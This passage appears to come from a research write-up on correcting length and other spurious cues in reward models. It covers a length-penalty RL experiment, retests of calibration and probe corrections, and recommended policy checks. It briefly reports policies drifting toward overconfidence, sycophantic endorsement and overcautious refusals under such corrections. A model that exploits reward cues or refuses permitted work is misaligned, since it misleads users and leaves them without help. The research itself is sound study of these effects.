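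The proof only applies when the audit responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do come from it, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$ without training anything, by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ or $e^{r'/\beta}$. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that are rare under the starting policy.

The companion theorem is that $\Delta J$, together with $\Delta_j$ for every other spurious cue, is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is useful in practice as a list of what to measure. A developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious cues.

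Benchmarks can still be useful predictors, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

Ranking accuracy also can't detect a change in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, all the rankings stay the same, but the policy behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled and stays closer to its starting point.

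### Training under a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in the response. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, and trained four times at each setting with different random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

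Accuracy was measured on MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, which the model answers in its own words. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right. The measure of sycophancy was how often the model dropped a correct answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
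|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| Correct answers dropped | 0.65 | 0.58 [0.52, 0.64] | 0.65 [0.59, 0.70] | 0.60 [0.54, 0.66] |

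Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels after training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the later changes. Stated confidence also became less informative. A correct answer had a 72% chance of coming with higher confidence than a wrong one without the penalty, and a 65% chance with a penalty of 8.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They suggest that it happens because reward models score confident answers higher and a length penalty discourages hedging. Leng and colleagues independently support the claim about confidence, finding that reward models score a response higher when a higher confidence figure is added to otherwise identical text. But the experiment that found the change doesn't test whether the reward for confidence caused it.

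The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without a length penalty and by 43 points with a penalty of 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4. It isn't obvious why a length penalty should make trivia answers wrong, since they are usually only a few words long. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the model refused more questions, though they think this is unlikely.

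The size of the penalty may also matter. Ordinary training had lengthened responses by 12 tokens, and the penalty of 4 brought them back to about their original length with no statistically clear loss of accuracy. The clear harm appeared with the penalty of 8, which made responses 22 tokens shorter than before training, so it looks at least partly like overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues instead interpret the penalty of 4 as an intermediate stage that four runs are too few to show clearly, which also fits the data.

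The unchanged "Are you sure?" results don't rule out a shift towards other kinds of sycophancy. In a separate analysis, the team examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's conduct were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, which the "Are you sure?" test doesn't measure. When the same models gave only a verdict on who was at fault, the verdict wasn't reliably related to the length of their full responses.

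The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so similar effects may take a different form in other setups. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained under a length penalty began giving overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues described these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

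### Retesting two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two methods that correct a reward model after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* introduced one of them, which changes only the scores. It fits a smooth curve that estimates reward from a response's length in characters, using many scored responses. At each length, it runs a weighted regression on the responses closest to that length, so the curve can bend where the relation between length and reward changes. It then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

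The other method, from *One Bias After Another* (2026) by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, changes the reward model's internal activations. It takes the final-layer activation $h$ at the last token, just before the model turns it into a score. The average activation for long responses minus the average for short ones gives a direction for length. Scaled to a unit vector $p$, this direction serves as a linear probe, and the method removes it:

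$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along that direction. A developer can remove several cues by making their directions perpendicular first.

For the retest, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best one, with and without the corrections. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration appeared to work when the team pooled the responses to all prompts, as the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

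Best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the responses to one prompt are essays, the responses to another are calendar dates, and the essays score higher. Length and reward then correlate across the two prompts, even if length has no effect on how the reward model ranks two essays. Subtracting the overall trend would penalise the longer essay even though its length had not raised its score.

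The table gives the correlation among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | With probe | With calibration | Win rate, probe | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
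| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration made all four newer reward models favour shorter responses to the same prompt, and in three of them the correlation between length and reward became stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calibration left all five models, including the old DeBERTa model, favouring longer responses. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 62.1% without correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% with the probe. Almost all of the probe's gain came from the DeBERTa model.

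The correlation between length and reward within prompts doesn't reliably predict win rate. Among the calibrated models, the smallest Skywork model had the strongest preference for short responses but also the best win rate. The probe brought the Allen model's correlation close to zero but produced the worst win rate in the table. These results support measuring the selected responses directly, but they don't show that another cue replaced length, because the team tracked only length.

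The comparison also isn't independent, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both the probe and the retest. The team ran calibration at one fixed strength without tuning it for each reward model, as its developers had done, so a tuned version might do better.

### What published methods report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reports enough evidence to establish a clean success by the review's standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting the retests of calibration and the probe. Another 12 found that the policy's quality improved but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although confidence is one of the cues most likely to change under a length correction.

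The result is better evidence about reporting than about how often corrections fail, because the standard is demanding and a method can work well even if no one has measured every relevant side effect.

### What carries over to synthetic data

Subtracting a cue from a finished reward does not change the weights on other cues, but retraining on new pairs can. In the linear model from earlier, training on tied pairs that differed in only one of two related cues raised the weight on the other. Synthetic data can therefore cause substitution in the reward model before any policy training. A benchmark that covers the second cue could detect this substitution, but not how a policy trained on that reward would behave.

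The definitions of the outcomes apply to any two policies, however a developer produced them. The impossibility proof covers only subtracting a cue from a fixed reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the result to extend to methods that change the data, but they give no separate proof.

Well-made pairs may also do less harm than a length penalty. A penalty reduces the reward for every added token, including tokens that express a needed doubt. If a pair prefers a concise answer to a padded one with the same caveats, training on it should not make the reward model score caveats lower. This advantage depends on the rewriting model keeping the caveats, and the length-penalty experiment provides no evidence for or against it.

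The existing results for data methods are hard to classify. Lamparth and colleagues think the losses from length balancing fit overcorrection, but they can't rule out substitution because nobody measured the other cues. Some recent reward models favour short responses, even short wrong solutions to mathematics problems over long correct ones, and Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to data that developers had selected to reduce length bias. However, only one of the four newer models in the retest favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval before correction. Africa and Mani found that harmful compliance rose after consistency training, which Lamparth and colleagues count as an earlier case of substitution that wasn't called that at the time.

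A benchmark can also understate the benefit of new data. Shen and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, fine-tuned a reward model on contrast instructions, which are similar prompts that call for different answers. This changed the reward model's accuracy on preference tests by at most one point, but people found the resulting policy useful more often, 57.8% of the time compared with 50.9%.

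The evidence for RRM and Crome is similar, in that judge models preferred the responses their reward models helped to train or select. These results address the quality of those responses, which scores on fixed pairs can't establish, but they don't show whether the improvement came with a side effect. If the judge model also favours confident answers, a shift towards confidence could look like an improvement. Crome's slightly better results on harmful prompts do cover one possible side effect.

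RRM's off-topic pairs balance every surface feature at once, which gives some protection against substitution. Its proof that surface features lose their influence depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that a response written for another prompt always loses. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the method builds these assumptions into the data rather than learning them from people's preferences. The two-step rule that can preserve a length bias could also preserve a bias toward confidence.

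### Checks on the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on the responses it leads to. The main checks are:

- Use the original and corrected rewards in best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement-learning run, then compare the quality of the responses and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model lineages. Their own length-penalty experiment used only one.
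- Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
- Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because a change in scale alone can alter the policy.
- Measure reliance on a cue among responses to the same prompt, not just across all prompts.
- If the correction's strength comes from data, estimate it on at least two datasets, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model, and see whether the outcome changes.

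They advise developers who correct several cues together to claim only that they found no substitution among the cues they measured.

If quality falls, they suggest trying fractions of the correction, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters. If one of these gives better responses than the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the cue probably carried information that the policy needed. With synthetic data, a developer could run a similar test by varying the share of corrective pairs and training a policy at each setting.
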